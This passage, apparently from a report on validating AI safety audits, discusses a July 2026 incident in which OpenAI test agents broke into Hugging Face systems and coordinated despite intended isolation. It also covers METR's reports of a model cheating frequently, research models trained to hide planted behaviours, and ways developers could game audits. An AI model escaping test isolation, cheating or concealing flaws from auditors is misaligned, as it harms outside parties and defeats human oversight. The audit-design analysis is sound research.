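Researchers can also start from an incident and examine what assessors knew beforehand. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its agents were probably responsible.

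Two earlier findings by METR suggested a risk of something like the July attack. In May, METR warned that AI companies' own agents could start a rogue deployment, and in June it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated frequently. Researchers would have to check which models took part in the attack before treating Sol's cheating as a warning about them.

OpenAI's monitoring, which had caught some of Sol's misbehaviour, had also partly reassured METR. The incident weakens that reassurance, because Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI had identified its own agents' role. METR and Redwood's review of the monitoring began only on 21 July. An earlier review might have exposed the same vulnerabilities in time, but the published summary doesn't show whether any of them contributed to the incident.

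A full study would compare these findings with OpenAI's system cards and test plans to establish whether OpenAI had claimed that agents couldn't reach outside systems during tests, what evidence supported the claim and whether any outsider had checked it. The attack happened during a test, so a framework that covered only whether a product was safe to release would have included no relevant claim. The incident therefore supports the case for the company-wide audits that Brundage and colleagues propose. Validation studies should also count any harm that testing causes, because otherwise a framework that moved danger from products into tests could look better than it is.

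Hindsight could easily bias such a study, because anyone who knows about the attack will notice the warnings that came true and overlook those that didn't. METR's statement about rogue deployments also included no probability or date, so it would have been hard to prove wrong if no attack had happened in July.

To reduce this bias, researchers could collect documents written before 11 July about many tests, most of which went smoothly. They would remove names and dates, then ask assessors to estimate the chance of specific events, such as an agent reaching an outside system. If the assessors gave much higher estimates for the Hugging Face test than for the others, that would be some evidence that the documents contained a usable warning. Qualified assessors who couldn't recognise the case would be hard to find, and one incident can't establish how often the framework would succeed.

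### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

None of these studies would show that using the framework makes systems safer. The most relevant experiment comes from environmental regulation. Since 1996, many factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had been required to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to change the system for about half of 473 plants, which they chose at random. The new rules had four parts:

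- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the work.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings on unannounced visits.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeated ones.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below that limit. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, less than the usual cost of taking and analysing the samples, so some auditors had probably not taken all their readings.

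The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by 80%. Pollution also fell modestly, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully under the new ones, which suggests that the improvement came from the auditors' incentives rather than better auditors.

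The experiment is strong evidence that auditors' honesty can depend on who chooses, pays and checks them. But Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. Copying only the central payment might bring much less benefit. The researchers also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

The comparison with AI is weakest on measurement. A second engineer can measure the same pollutants at the same chimney, but two competent, honest red teams may get different results. Gujarat's regulator could also close a plant, whereas a critical audit in Illinois won't stop a release. Better information might change AI developers' behaviour less if nobody acts on it.

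There are so few frontier developers that researchers could randomise safety claims instead of companies. Suppose each release comes with 20 claims. Researchers choose ten at random for a centrally funded audit with unannounced checks, and the developer checks the rest. After release, a separate team that doesn't know which claims were audited tests all 20. Ten releases would provide 100 claims in each group, though claims about the same release wouldn't be fully independent. The developer's staff might become more careful about every claim, which would be good for safety but would hide part of the audit's effect.

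### Gaming the framework

Once a verdict affects sales, fines or release dates, developers have a reason to aim for a good verdict instead of a safe system. They could tune a model on the published tests, word their claims to be easy to satisfy, or behave better while auditors are present. Gujarat's plants knew their audit dates in advance, so they could have run their pollution controls harder on those days. The cluster of readings just below the legal limit was another warning sign, and regulators could look for similar patterns in AI, such as an unusual number of results just short of a danger threshold.

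Developers could also make auditing harder without meaning to. AuditBench trained models not to admit to their planted behaviours, and the more effective form of this training made the models harder to investigate. A developer that retrained a model on every conversation in which auditors found a problem might likewise remove the signs of a flaw without fixing it.

An outside body could write two sets of questions to the same specification, publish one and keep the other secret. If a model refused 98% of harmful requests in the public set but only 85% in the secret set, the gap would suggest that the developer had fitted the model to the public questions. The testers would first have to confirm that the two sets are equally difficult by running both on models built before the public set was published.

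A developer that hosts the model can record the questions, so testers can't reuse a secret set for long. Secrecy also makes errors like those in *Auditing the Audit* harder for outsiders to spot. Brundage and colleagues want to protect audit criteria from gaming and give companies a chance to correct factual errors. Testers could do both by recording the result, then showing the developer the questions and not using those questions again.

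Rotating auditors might prevent them from becoming too close to a company, but it wasn't enough in Gujarat. The old rules there barred an audit firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. Reporting was still corrupt because a plant could replace one lenient auditor with another. Rotation is more likely to work if someone other than the company chooses the next auditor. In frontier AI, rotation would also require a small number of specialists to spend more of their time learning how each company works.

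The auditors need checking too. Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund independent studies of audit quality and publish the results. Those studies could include trials in which the organisers plant flaws and measure each auditor's detection and false-alarm rates. The organisers would need new flaws each time, because auditors would soon learn to look for the old ones.
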